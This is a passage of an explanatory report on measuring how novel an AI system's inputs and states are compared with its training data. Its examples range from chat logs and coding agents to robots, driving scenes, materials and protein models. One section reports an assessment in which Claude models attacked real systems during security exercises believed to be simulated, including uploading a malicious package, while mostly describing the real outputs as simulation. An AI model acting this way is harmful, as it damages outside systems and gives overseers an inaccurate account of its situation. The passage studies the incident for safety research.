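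Some of the matches above 0.8 are probably false, as some were in the search of OLMo 3's training data. Cheema and colleagues tested a standard matching system on pairs of related questions from the website Quora, which people had labelled as duplicates or not. At a threshold of 0.7, about 10% of the matches were wrong, even with a second model to check them. Pairs such as "Why is X good?" and "Why is X bad?" typically cause these errors. Raising the threshold to 0.97 reduced the errors to 3%, but the system then found only about a fifth of the true duplicates.

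The researchers used only the first request in each LMSYS conversation. WildChat conversations average 2.52 exchanges, and a later request such as "make it shorter" may be among the most common in the log even though the text to be shortened is new to it.

### Matching user logs to training data

All these figures compare requests with other requests, not with training data, and the two comparisons can easily give different results. A textbook physics question may appear in a log for the first time and still have hundreds of copies in the pretraining text. Thousands of people may ask about a new phone within a week of its release, but the training data of a model trained the year before will contain nothing about it.

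No published study seems to have matched a log of real user requests against a model's full training corpus. The closest studies substitute something else for the requests or the corpus. Barmina and colleagues searched full corpora, but for everyday sentences and other prompts they chose. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) took 72,839 prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but searched a large text collection for passages from the models' replies, not for the prompts.

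*Consent in Crisis* (2024) compares uses of ChatGPT in WildChat with the kinds of website that dominate public training data. Sexual role-play made up 12% of the recorded interactions, while sexual content made up less than 1% of the largest web domains in C4, a widely used training corpus. Creative writing was also common in use but poorly represented on the web. This is good evidence that topics shift, but it cannot show how many individual requests lack a match in the training data, because a topic that makes up 1% of a huge corpus may still supply millions of examples.

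*A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) compared prompts that users gave image generators with captions from LAION, a public collection of captioned images that many of these models train on. A two-dimensional map of the embeddings showed a clear gap between the prompts and the captions. The gap may largely reflect style, because a caption describes an existing picture while a prompt often lists the qualities of a desired one. Reducing embeddings to two dimensions can also exaggerate gaps.

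Researchers can now compare user requests directly with training data, because WildChat and the training data for models such as OLMo 3 are both public. The requests would need to come from a log newer than the training data, since developers also use WildChat conversations for fine-tuning.

### Driving scenes as mileage grows

Developers of self-driving cars face the same question when deciding whether they have recorded enough driving. They divide recordings into short scenes and sort these into types, for example by road layout, weather and what other vehicles are doing.

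*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) asks how many scenes a dataset needs before it is likely to include every type above a given frequency. For a single type with probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent scenes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A developer needs about 3/p scenes to have a 95% chance of recording at least one example of a scene type that occurs with probability p. For a type that occurs once in 10,000 scenes, that is about 30,000 scenes. Recording all of 1,000 such types with the same confidence takes about 99,000 scenes. Even then, rarer types may be missing, and their combined probability, called the missing mass, can be large if the distribution has a heavy tail.

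Real recordings show how much the result depends on the list of types. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) used drone footage of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They found over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, such as following a steady vehicle or being cut off by another car. About 25% of the recorded moments fitted none of the categories, but adding one more, for the ordinary case of driving with no vehicle ahead, would have covered them all.

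Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, labelled 90,000 real scenes from vehicles operated by the company Nuro. The labels covered 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a car turning across another's path. For 45 of the types, the split between scenes with and without the conflict was more uneven than 70 to 30. A vision-language model supplied most of the labels, and in a test it matched all the reference labels for 76% of scenes. Labelling errors are a problem for the Good–Turing estimate because a type that appears only once may be a mistake. A fixed list also cannot reveal conflicts that are missing from it, and the study does not report how the number of observed types grew with mileage.

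In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) measured this growth in simulated driving. They ran the CARLA traffic simulator 100 times for five minutes each and analysed every run from each vehicle's viewpoint. This gave 1,104 hours of driving, divided into 113,767 segments, which they classified by several sets of features.

| Features used to define a class (simulated data) | Share of possible classes seen |
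|---|---|
| Road layout, signs and manoeuvres | 100%, after 12,233 segments |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97%, after about 59,000 segments |
| Pedestrians crossing in different surroundings | Over 90% |
| Interactions with vehicles and pedestrians | 72% |
| Road layout combined with interactions | 48% |
| All features combined | 26% |

The same drives therefore look complete or mostly incomplete depending on how finely one divides them into classes. With road layout and interactions combined, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained 75% of the segments, so the distribution had a long tail.

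The estimated chance that the next segment belongs to an unseen class is far below 74%, even though only 26% of the classes appeared. With all features combined, 3,702 classes never appeared, which implies that about 1,300 did. Even if each of those had appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate would be 1,300/113,767, or about 1.1%, so the true estimate must be lower. Many of the missing classes are very rare or may be impossible on the three maps used. For instance, the only junction with a yield sign was on a small side road that rarely has heavy traffic.

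This limit applies only to more driving from the same simulation, and it may be too optimistic even there. The 1,104 hours come from just over eight hours of simulated time, recorded from up to 200 vehicles at once, so many segments share the same weather and traffic and are far from independent. A segment averages about 35 seconds, so even a 1% chance per segment would produce an unseen class about once an hour.

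## Measuring novelty for agents that act in many steps

An agent's situation depends partly on its own earlier actions, whereas a chat request comes from a user. If the coding agent starts the customer-table migration by copying the old records, it soon faces a half-filled table. If it starts by running the project's tests, it may face a list of failures instead. Two agents that receive the same 10,000 requests will therefore encounter different states. A novelty rate for states describes an agent together with its environment, and it can change when the developer updates the agent, even if the requests stay the same.

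The reference set also depends on how the agent learned. If the agent imitated recorded expert runs, the set contains the states the experts reached. If it learned by practising, the set contains the states that earlier versions of the agent reached, and the developer must have saved those runs to search them.

### From single steps to whole tasks

Suppose each step has a probability p of leading to an unseen state, and the steps are independent. The chance that a task of T steps contains at least one unseen state is

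1 − (1 − p)^T

With p = 1% and T = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Steps in a real task are rarely independent. When a copy fails halfway, the database may stay in an unusual state for the next 20 steps, and all 20 steps may be new for the same reason. If 1% of steps are new but they come in runs of 20, a 100-step task contains 0.05 such runs on average, so only about 5% of tasks are affected. A company with a log of whole tasks should count the affected tasks directly.

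### When one mistake leads to others

An unseen state matters more if it makes the agent act badly, because bad actions can lead to further unseen states. Ross and Bagnell proved the standard result on this in 2010, for agents that imitate an expert. Let e be the agent's error rate, meaning the average share of steps at which it would choose a different action from the expert in the states that the expert reaches. Let each bad step cost at most 1. Over a task of T steps, the agent's expected cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

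e · T²

The square arises because e measures errors only in states that the expert reaches. After its first error, the agent may be in a state the expert never reached, with no examples to follow, and in the worst case it errs at every remaining step. If e = 0.1% and T = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 bad steps per task. The agent can reach this bound if all its errors in states the expert reaches fall on the first step, because an average of 0.1% over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of an error at step 1, and that error can make all 100 steps bad. If errors are equally likely at every step, the worst case is about 5 bad steps. If each error affected only its own step, the expected number of bad steps would be e · T, or 0.1.

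The expected number of bad steps stays proportional to T if the agent's error rate stays near e in the states it reaches itself, and if a competent agent could recover from any single mistake with at most u additional bad steps. The bound is then u · e · T, or 0.3 bad steps in the example when u = 3. The environment largely determines u. The coding agent can undo a bad edit with version control, but it can't restore deleted customer records without a backup.

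Training can reduce the error rate. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the agent act, having the expert label the right action in each state it reached, and adding those labeled states to the training data. Reinforcement learning also exposes an agent to the results of its own mistakes. A half-finished migration may therefore be familiar from reinforcement learning even if it is new relative to the expert runs.

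Errors can also spread through a language agent's memory of the task. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that an unusual reply from a tool stays in the agent's history, so it can affect every later decision. The formulas above do not estimate how often this happens. The bound of e · T² is a worst case, and an agent that copes well with unseen states will do much better.

### What counts as a state

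A language agent's full state is its latest observation plus its history. Checking whether that exact state appeared in training is almost useless, because the history soon includes file names, timestamps and error messages that no training run contains. Once the history includes one new item, every later history is new too.

Matching only the latest observation avoids this problem but discards the context. For example, the message "permission denied" must appear many thousands of times in the training data, but it is much less common right after an agent has moved half of a live customer table.

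A compromise is to group similar steps. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) embedded each action and the environment's response to it, then clustered similar pairs with an algorithm that leaves outliers unassigned. It represented each run as a sequence of cluster numbers. To measure novelty, a developer could build the clusters from training runs and count the steps in deployment that fit none of them.

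Gill and colleagues instead used the clusters to predict whether a run would succeed. They ran each task 50 times per model and built separate clusters for each task, which a company cannot do when each request arrives once. On three agent benchmarks, the best simple classifiers using embedded actions and replies predicted success with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.95. Adding the agent's written reasoning did not improve the predictions, and using the order of the clusters rarely improved them much. A state defined by actions and replies therefore seems to keep much of the information relevant to whether a run succeeds.

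Another option is to embed the last few steps together and search the training runs for the closest match. A longer window includes more context but usually makes more states look new. It also gives a single unusual line less influence on the embedding.

The next table applies these definitions to the coding agent's log, assuming each of the 10,000 requests took 40 steps. The rates are invented.

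| Definition of a state | New when | Steps that are new (invented) | Tasks with a new step (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation and full history | No identical text exists | 98% | 100% |
| Latest observation only | No identical text exists | 71% | 100% |
| Last five steps | Best similarity is below 0.9 | 14% | 68% |
| Latest action and reply | The pair fits no training cluster | 1.2% | 22% |

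If new states occurred independently at each step, 38% of the tasks in the last row would contain at least one. The actual figure is 22%, so the new states are concentrated in fewer tasks.

For robots, a verbal description omits too much, so a robot's state has to include the scene. *RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for writing robot tests in ordinary language, notes that two tasks with identical descriptions can produce different results because their starting positions or tolerances differ.

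### Comparing robot tasks with demonstrations

RADAR is a method for comparing a robot's test tasks with its training data. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, designed it for datasets of demonstrations, each of which records an instruction, camera images and the robot's movements. RADAR puts each test task in one of three classes:

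- **In-distribution:** at least one demonstration starts from a matching scene and shows the right movements.
- **Visual generalisation:** no demonstration matches in both respects, but at least one shows the right movements in a scene that looks different.
- **Behavioural generalisation:** no demonstration shows the right movements.

Unlike most of the measures described so far, RADAR treats new behaviour separately from new appearance. Suppose a robot arm has to put a lemon on a plate. If the training data include the same scene in slightly different light, the task is in-distribution. If they include the scene only with extra objects on the table, the task requires visual generalisation. If the lemon was always somewhere else in the training data, the arm has to move differently, so the task requires behavioural generalisation.

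The method has the same two stages as the search for semantic duplicates. It first retrieves the demonstrations whose opening image and instruction are most similar to those of the test task. It measures similarity using embeddings from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. A vision-language model, which reads images and text, then compares the test task with each retrieved demonstration. It checks a list of possible differences, such as lighting, object positions and object shapes, before classifying the pair. Software combines these classifications into a class for the task.

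Gao and colleagues tested both stages on a two-armed robot, ALOHA 2, with more than 2,300 variations of three kinds of task. For each test task, they built datasets with known right answers. With embeddings from the robot models, over 95% of the full matches were within the closest 5% of the data. Examples with the right movements but a different-looking scene were harder to find. With the best embeddings, 80 to 90% of these were within the closest 5 to 10%, while general image and text embeddings did much worse. The robot embeddings tended to place scenes that required different movements farther away than scenes that only looked different. The general embeddings did not do this reliably.

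The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of task. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified correctly using 20 retrieved demonstrations.

| Task family | In-distribution | Visual | Behavioural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 94.9 | 82.7 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| Unzipping a lunch bag | 93.8 | 71.4 | 54.0 | 72.8 |
| Folding a dress | 98.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 55.2 |

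Guessing among the three classes would be right about 33% of the time. The judge had trouble with subtle differences, such as a slightly rotated bag or a dress in a different size. Its errors on tasks that required new behaviour always made the tasks look more familiar than they were. The judge made such errors on 46% of the lunch-bag tasks and 67% of the dress tasks.

As with semantic duplicates, small errors add up because one false match among the retrieved examples is enough to change the class. If errors were independent, a false-match rate of 3% per pair would produce the 54% accuracy in the table. Accuracy on the behavioural cases fell from 54% to 44% when the team retrieved 40 demonstrations for the lunch bag instead of 20.

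The team then used RADAR to compare 35 test tasks from an existing benchmark with Bridge V2, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. For each task, RADAR retrieved the 50 closest demonstrations. Many showed similar scenes and objects, but none showed the exact behaviour the task required, so all 35 tasks counted as behavioural generalisation relative to Bridge V2.

This result depends on the 50 retrieved examples and on the model's verdicts. In the controlled tests the judge rarely missed a full match, so it would probably have found one among the retrieved examples. It was much less reliable at recognising the right movements in a different-looking scene, and retrieval may have missed some demonstrations of such movements. The standard is also strict. Moving the lemon across the table requires a different arm movement but is a far smaller change than asking the robot to peel the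 lemon, yet RADAR puts both in the same class. Gao and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the change as future work.

The benchmark's designers had trained robots on a set of basic tasks and labelled the 35 test tasks by how they differed from those. When the reference set included the basic tasks, RADAR's classes matched the designers' labels for 27 of the 35. The team also ran RADAR on more than a million ALOHA 2 demonstrations. Its results mostly matched earlier human labels in the examples the team presents, but it sometimes detected people in the background of scenes that researchers had labelled in-distribution.

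RADAR examines only the first image and the instruction, so it can miss a difference that emerges during the task, such as a part that jams as the robot inserts it. To catch a difference that first appears at step 40 of a migration, one would have to repeat the comparison at later steps.

### The perplexity of environment states

When an environment describes its states in text, a language model can score how predictable each description is. Chen, Zhu and colleagues did this for five environments in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), using the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Two of these, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and FrozenLake (crossing ice without falling into holes), are games that show the board as rows of symbols. ALFWorld and WebShop describe household tasks and an online shop in ordinary language.

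| Environment | Perplexity of the original state | Perplexity with a description added | Possible values of a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 163.9 | 19.6 | 7 |
| FrozenLake | 187.1 | 15.4 | 6 |
| Sudoku | 15.5 | 7.3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 6.0 | Not tested | Does not apply |
| WebShop | 11.7 | Not tested | Does not apply |

Guessing at random among the seven Sokoban symbols would give a perplexity of 7. The model's perplexity of 163.9 means that it often assigned high probability to something other than a Sokoban symbol. Sudoku's perplexity is close to WebShop's, so Sudoku looks unfamiliar only when compared with random guessing.

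The middle column shows the measure's main weakness. When Chen and colleagues added the coordinates of the important objects, such as the player and the boxes, perplexity fell by a factor of 8 for Sokoban and 12 for FrozenLake, even though the games and their rules stayed the same. They therefore treat perplexity as an indication of how familiar the notation is.

Notation can still affect learning. The team trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and measured how often it succeeded on one attempt and on at least one of eight. In Sokoban, success on one attempt rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but success on at least one of eight fell from 47.3% to 34.0%, apparently because the model came to use a narrow range of solutions. Success on at least one of eight also fell in FrozenLake and Sudoku, but it rose in ALFWorld and WebShop. With coordinates added, the trained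 model solved 52.7% of Sokoban puzzles on one attempt. Some of that gain may have come from the coordinates themselves, because they give the positions of objects that the model would otherwise have to locate on the board.

### Breaking one assumption of a successful run

An agent can receive a familiar request in an environment that no longer works as the agent expects. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied this with command-line agents. Its system, AGNI, takes a task that an agent has solved and lists the assumptions behind the solution, for example that the agent can write to a certain folder. It then makes one of these assumptions false, perhaps by making the folder read-only. The instruction and the test of success stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change.

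AGNI takes tasks from three benchmarks and changes what the agent observes, which actions are available, which actions are permitted, or how the environment responds. It keeps a changed task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once. AGNI tests seven models on the resulting 345 pairs of original and changed tasks, with five attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

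| Benchmark | Pairs | Original, seven-model average | Changed, seven-model average | Original, GPT-5.5 | Changed, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1 | 53.4 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6 | 37.6 | 93.2 | 71.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2 | 39.8 | 88.8 | 79.7 |

The average drops were 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Success on the original tasks only partly predicted success on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 before the changes (94.5% against 92.7%) but much worse after (61.9% against 74.7%). GPT-5.5's results may be somewhat inflated, because every changed task had to be one it could solve.

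The models interacted with the altered part of the environment in 91 to 99% of runs, but they often recognised a problem without adapting to it. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised a problem in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% of all runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Stating the change in the instruction recovered about 72% of the lost performance on average.

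A measure that compares only requests would give both members of each pair the same score, because their wording is identical. The study does not establish that the changed states were new relative to the training data. Read-only folders are common, and the training data of all these models must have included text about them. The changes are new relative to one successful strategy, but finding out whether they were also absent from training would require searching the models' training runs.

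The effect of the training data is clearer for models that the team trained itself. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 ordinary Endless Terminals tasks, then trained another copy with half of them replaced by changed tasks. Success on held-out changed tasks rose from 11.1% to between 27.6% and 29.5%, depending on how the team chose the tasks, while success on the original tasks stayed about the same or rose slightly. Training on tasks that broke some assumptions therefore helped the model with tasks that broke other assumptions it had not met.

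### Changing the request, the tools or the replies

Lv and colleagues had more control over what was new, because they built both the training data and the environment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about places in Beijing with 12 tools, such as one that finds a place's name from its telephone number. They trained one version to imitate 6,050 worked examples and another by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct answers. They then tested both versions on 880 new questions, changing one part of the set-up at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the end of training. Where it gives a range, the result varied with which of three tools the team altered.

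| Part changed | Change | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same set-up as in training | 82 | 91 |
| Request | Vaguer or more roundabout wording | 78 | 75 |
| Request | Irrelevant text around the question | 75 | 61 |
| Tools | A random name for a familiar tool | 60–68 | 79–91 |
| Tools | A familiar name with a new function | 41–57 | 64–74 |
| Tools | Inputs and outputs swapped | 40 | 44 |
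| Replies | A different format | 82 | 90 |
| Replies | An empty reply from a tool | 46–62 | 50–69 |
| Replies | A message to use another tool | 49–65 | 89–90 |
| All three | Medical services instead of places | 59 | 88 |

The version trained by reinforcement learning did much better than the imitating version with new tool names and with messages that redirected it to another tool. It lost more points than the imitating version when the request changed, including 30 points when irrelevant text surrounded the question. Both versions did badly when the tools' inputs and outputs were swapped, so that a tool that had turned telephone numbers into names, for instance, now did the reverse. They tended to call the tools in the order they had learned, even though the instructions described the new order.

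These results are a reason not to report a single novelty rate for an agent. A new reply format barely lowered the score, while a reversal that changed a few words in the tool descriptions halved it. Separate rates for requests, tools and replies would at least show which part of the system has changed.

The experiment used one small model and a simple set of tools, so the sizes of the losses may not carry over to larger agents. It also tested tasks with no solution, which were new to the model because every question in the original training data had an answer. When a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed, only 0.2% of the imitating version's outputs stated that it could not answer. This rose to 99.6% after the team added disturbed runs to the training data, including some that ended in a refusal.

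### A familiar test with real consequences

A state can also look familiar while the consequences of acting in it are new. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes runs in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

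In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Anthropic then showed each tool output from that run to separate copies of the model, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said so at only 1% of its actions. Part of this gap may arise because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the model in the run could ignore the issue. But in 72% of cases, the model described the outputs as part of the simulation.

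The prompt resembled many other security exercises, so a comparison of requests would probably have rated it as ordinary. The situation was unusual because of what the network connection led to. To detect this, a novelty measure would need to represent the real systems that an action can affect. It could not reliably identify those systems from the wording of the prompt or the model's own account of its surroundings.

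### How often deployed agents meet unseen states

None of these studies measures how often this happens in ordinary use. Researchers chose the tasks that RADAR examined, and they introduced the changes in the terminal and tool-use experiments themselves. Singh and colleagues caution that their failure rates apply only to their tests. Anthropic does not know how often deployment produces the conditions that led to harmful actions in its simulations of the incidents. The counts of driving scenes come closer to measuring this, but they compare recordings with a list of scene types rather than with a model's training data.

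The company with the coding agent could make the measurement itself if it has saved the practice runs. It would define what counts as a state, use held-out practice runs to set the threshold for calling a state new, and search the remaining runs for each state the agent reaches in deployment. It should then record the first new state in each task separately from later ones, which may just be consequences of the first.

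Suppose 2,200 of the 10,000 tasks contain a new state, as in the last row of the invented table. Suppose also that the agent took 354,000 steps in total, counting each task through its first new state, or through its end if it had none. The chance of meeting a first new state is then 2,200/354,000, or about 0.62% per step. If that chance stayed the same in longer tasks, about 46% of 100-step tasks would contain a new state. Comparing the chance at step 10 with the chance at step 40 would test that assumption. A higher chance at step 40 would suggest that the agent drifts away from its training as it works.

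Developers already process logs at the necessary scale. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Searching for unseen states would take more computation per transcript because every step needs an embedding and a search. However, a random sample of a few thousand tasks would be enough for a useful estimate.

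## Checking whether measured novelty predicts errors

A developer who finds that 22% of tasks contain a new state still does not know whether the agent handles those tasks worse. A novelty score can help the developer decide which requests to check, or what training data to add, only if errors become more common as the score rises. To test this, the developer needs cases that the system did not train on and whose correct outcomes are known.

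### Plotting error against novelty

The developer scores every held-out case for novelty, groups the cases into bins by score and calculates the error rate in each bin. If the error rate rises with novelty, the developer then compares cases of equal difficulty, because unusual requests are often harder for anyone. The developer sets the threshold for "too new" at the score where the error rate starts to exceed the rate users expect from earlier validation.

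Suppose engineers check the coding agent's work on 1,000 of its logged requests and estimate how long each would take a person. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Best similarity to the training data | Requests | Failed | Failed, tasks under an hour | Failed, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 690 | 14% | 10% of 550 | 30% of 140 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 220 | 20% | 10% of 110 | 30% of 110 |
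| Below 0.8 | 90 | 32% | 20% of 25 | 37% of 65 |

If the failure rate expected from validation were 15%, the threshold would be a similarity of 0.9. But the requests between 0.8 and 0.9 fail more often only because more of them are long. With the same mix of lengths as the first row, the requests below 0.8 would fail 23% of the time, so about half of the rise from 14% to 32% remains. Even that half could be due to chance, since only 25 short tasks fall below 0.8. The company should check more low-similarity requests before drawing conclusions.

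The raw failure rate is the right one for deciding which requests a person should review, because a failure does the same harm whatever its cause. The adjusted rate is more useful for deciding whether to train on more tasks like these.

The held-out cases also have to be as far from the training data as the deployment cases are. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, give an example where testing on closer cases makes a model look more accurate. The model predicts the number of plant species across South America from climate and elevation, but its training data come from survey plots that lie in a few clusters. When they held out random plots, the model reached an R² of 0.71, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. R² fell to 0.47 when they held out plots whose distances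 to the nearest training plot matched those of the locations across the continent where the model would be used. The coding agent's practice tasks would cause the same problem if many were variants of one another.

### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists have turned this check into a standard method. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) define a model's "area of applicability" as the area where its cross-validation error holds on average. Cross-validation splits the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others.

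The method first rescales every input variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then multiplies each variable by its importance to the trained model, measured by how much the error grows when someone shuffles that variable's values. A difference in a variable that the model hardly uses therefore adds little distance. The dissimilarity index of a new location k is

DI(k) = distance from k to the nearest training point / average distance between training points

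In the paper's example, the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29, or 1.07. An index of 0 means that a training point has the same inputs as the new point.

To set the threshold, the method computes the same index for each training point, using the nearest point in a different fold. These values measure how much each point differed from the data used to predict it during cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma tried six thresholds on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training values, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average.

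In one simulation, the model was trained on 50 random locations to predict a quantity between 0 and 1. Its cross-validation error was 0.08 (a root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight). The error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside. The index correlated at 0.71 with the size of the error, or 0.62 without the importance weights. Disagreement among the model's 500 decision trees, the usual measure of uncertainty for this type of model, did not follow the pattern of the true errors.

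The threshold depends on the kind of validation. When Meyer and Pebesma sampled ten points around each of the 50 locations, random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021, while leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039. The threshold from random cross-validation produced a small area with a true error of 0.024, and the threshold from leaving out clusters produced a much larger area with a true error of 0.043. Each estimate was roughly right for its own area, so a user can quote the lower error only for the smaller area.

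Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that these simulations favour the method. The inputs almost fully determined the quantity being predicted, so missing coverage was the main source of error. In a noisier task, the index would predict errors less well. The choice of threshold is also unsettled. *waywiser* (2023), which describes another software package for the method, gives the rule from the version published in 2021. This rule sets the threshold at the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. That threshold would lie above 99.6% of the values if they followed a bell curve, and above about 95% if they tailed off exponentially.

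The index also does not distinguish a location near one isolated training point from a location surrounded by many. Meyer and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many training points lie within the threshold distance. Their software can fit a curve of cross-validation error against the index and use it to estimate the error at each location. For the coding agent, such a curve would give an expected failure rate for each request, which is more informative than labeling the request "inside" or "outside".

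### Materials with elements missing from the training data

Materials science is a good field for this test because researchers can control what a model trains on. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, created over 700 tasks that would normally count as out-of-distribution. For each, they removed one group of materials from a database, trained a model on the rest and tested it on the removed group. A group might contain every material with a certain element, with any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or with a certain crystal symmetry. They focused on predicting formation energy, the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements.

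Most of the tasks were easy. The best model, a neural network called ALIGNN, reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements left out of one database, and a much simpler model made of decision trees did so for 68%. Leaving out a type of crystal symmetry made even less difference, perhaps because a slightly distorted cubic crystal no longer counts as cubic but still has almost the same structure.

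To find out why, the team examined where the removed materials lay relative to the training data. They compressed each model's representation of the materials to a two-dimensional map and estimated the density of training points at every test point. They counted a test material as covered if the density at its point was above 0.001.

| Left out of training | Test materials covered by the training data |
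|---|---|
| Any element in the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Structures with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

Coverage predicted accuracy within tasks as well as between them. With oxygen left out, R² was above 0.9 for the few covered materials and close to 0 for the others. With magnesium left out, predictions were much worse for the uncovered quarter of materials than for the rest. Average error fell as density rose, although some materials in sparse regions had small errors.

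Li and colleagues conclude that most tests labelled out-of-distribution only measure interpolation. Their evidence for "most" is weaker than the number of tasks suggests, because they report coverage for a few examples and give no total. We can't infer coverage on the other tasks from good accuracy, because that would assume the relationship being tested. The 0.001 cut-off is also arbitrary, and a two-dimensional map can distort distances.

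The clearest difference between covered and uncovered tasks appeared when the team added training data. For structures with five or more elements, the error fell steadily, as it does on ordinary test data. For materials containing fluorine, the error rose as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 structures. For materials containing hydrogen, it rose fivefold in the largest database as the training set grew from 10,000 to 1,000,000 structures. The extra data contained no hydrogen, and the model's predictions for hydrogen compounds became increasingly biased towards high energies. If a company's agent fails on a kind of request far from its training data, more practice tasks may not help unless some of them are of that kind.

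### Proteins and the drugs that bind to them

Drug designers use co-folding models to predict the joint structure of a protein and a ligand, a small molecule that binds to it. These models learn from public databases of structures, so researchers can compare a new case with the likely training data. The benchmark Runs N' Poses contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes graded by similarity to training structures. A training structure counts as similar if it has a similar ligand in a similar position within a similar protein pocket.

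Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested seven co-folding models on this benchmark in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*. They measured how well similarity separated complexes with a correct top prediction from those with a wrong one. The average AUROC was 0.771, so similarity was useful but far from decisive. Among the sets of 25 predictions for complexes with a similarity of at least 80%, 367 contained no correct prediction.

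Computing the Runs N' Poses measure also requires the true position of the ligand, so it can help explain past errors, but a chemist cannot use it to anticipate errors on a new molecule. Measures that need only the protein's sequence or the ligand's chemical formula are available in advance, but they predicted success less well.

In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) examined a different task, predicting how strongly a ligand binds. For each of 18,759 complexes, they counted the structures in a public database whose proteins belong to the same family, meaning their sequences are at least about 30% identical. This count, which they call family support, ranged from 1 to more than 300. Within each range of support, they calculated the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength. They used only complexes from a fixed range of binding strengths, because a wider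 range would raise the correlation even if the predictions were no better.

The next table shows how much higher the correlation was for families with more than 300 structures than for families with one. All five methods were tested on the same complexes.

| Method | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|
| Nesso-1, a co-folding model | +0.446 |
| smina, a fixed scoring formula | +0.130 |
| gnina, a learned scoring function | +0.067 |
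| Nearest-neighbour model that never trained on the test family | −0.035 |
| Random forest that never trained on the test family | −0.082 |

The last two methods are controls for difficulty. They did not do better in well-studied families, as they should have if binding were simply easier to predict there, so familiarity is a more likely explanation for Nesso-1's gain. The effect also remained after adjusting for protein length, publication year, type of measurement and ligand similarity. For families with at most five structures, the random forest did better than Nesso-1, with a correlation of 0.411 against 0.324.

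Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues divided the complexes by both family support and ligand similarity. Nesso-1's correlation rose from about 0.1 to about 0.5 with family support but did not rise with ligand similarity, so they attribute the effect mainly to familiar protein families. They add that family support is only a proxy for training exposure and that the study cannot prove memorisation. Well-studied families may differ in other ways that help a co-folding model but not a random forest.

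A smaller experiment on predicting ligand positions shows why the control for difficulty matters. The fixed formula smina succeeded on 86% of 50 proteins from large families and 62% of 50 proteins without known relatives. Smina had not learned from either group, so the second group was probably harder. The learned method DiffDock-L succeeded on 54% of the first group and 18% of the second. Smina's success rate fell by 24 points and DiffDock-L's by 36, so roughly two-thirds of DiffDock-L's drop could reflect difficulty.

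The team also gave the co-folding model Boltz-2 an alignment of related protein sequences as input. Its success on the 50 isolated proteins rose from 2% to 46%, while its success on the other 50 stayed at 66%. The training data had not changed, so much of the failure on unfamiliar families came from missing input information rather than a lack of similar training examples.

### Choosing the axis of similarity

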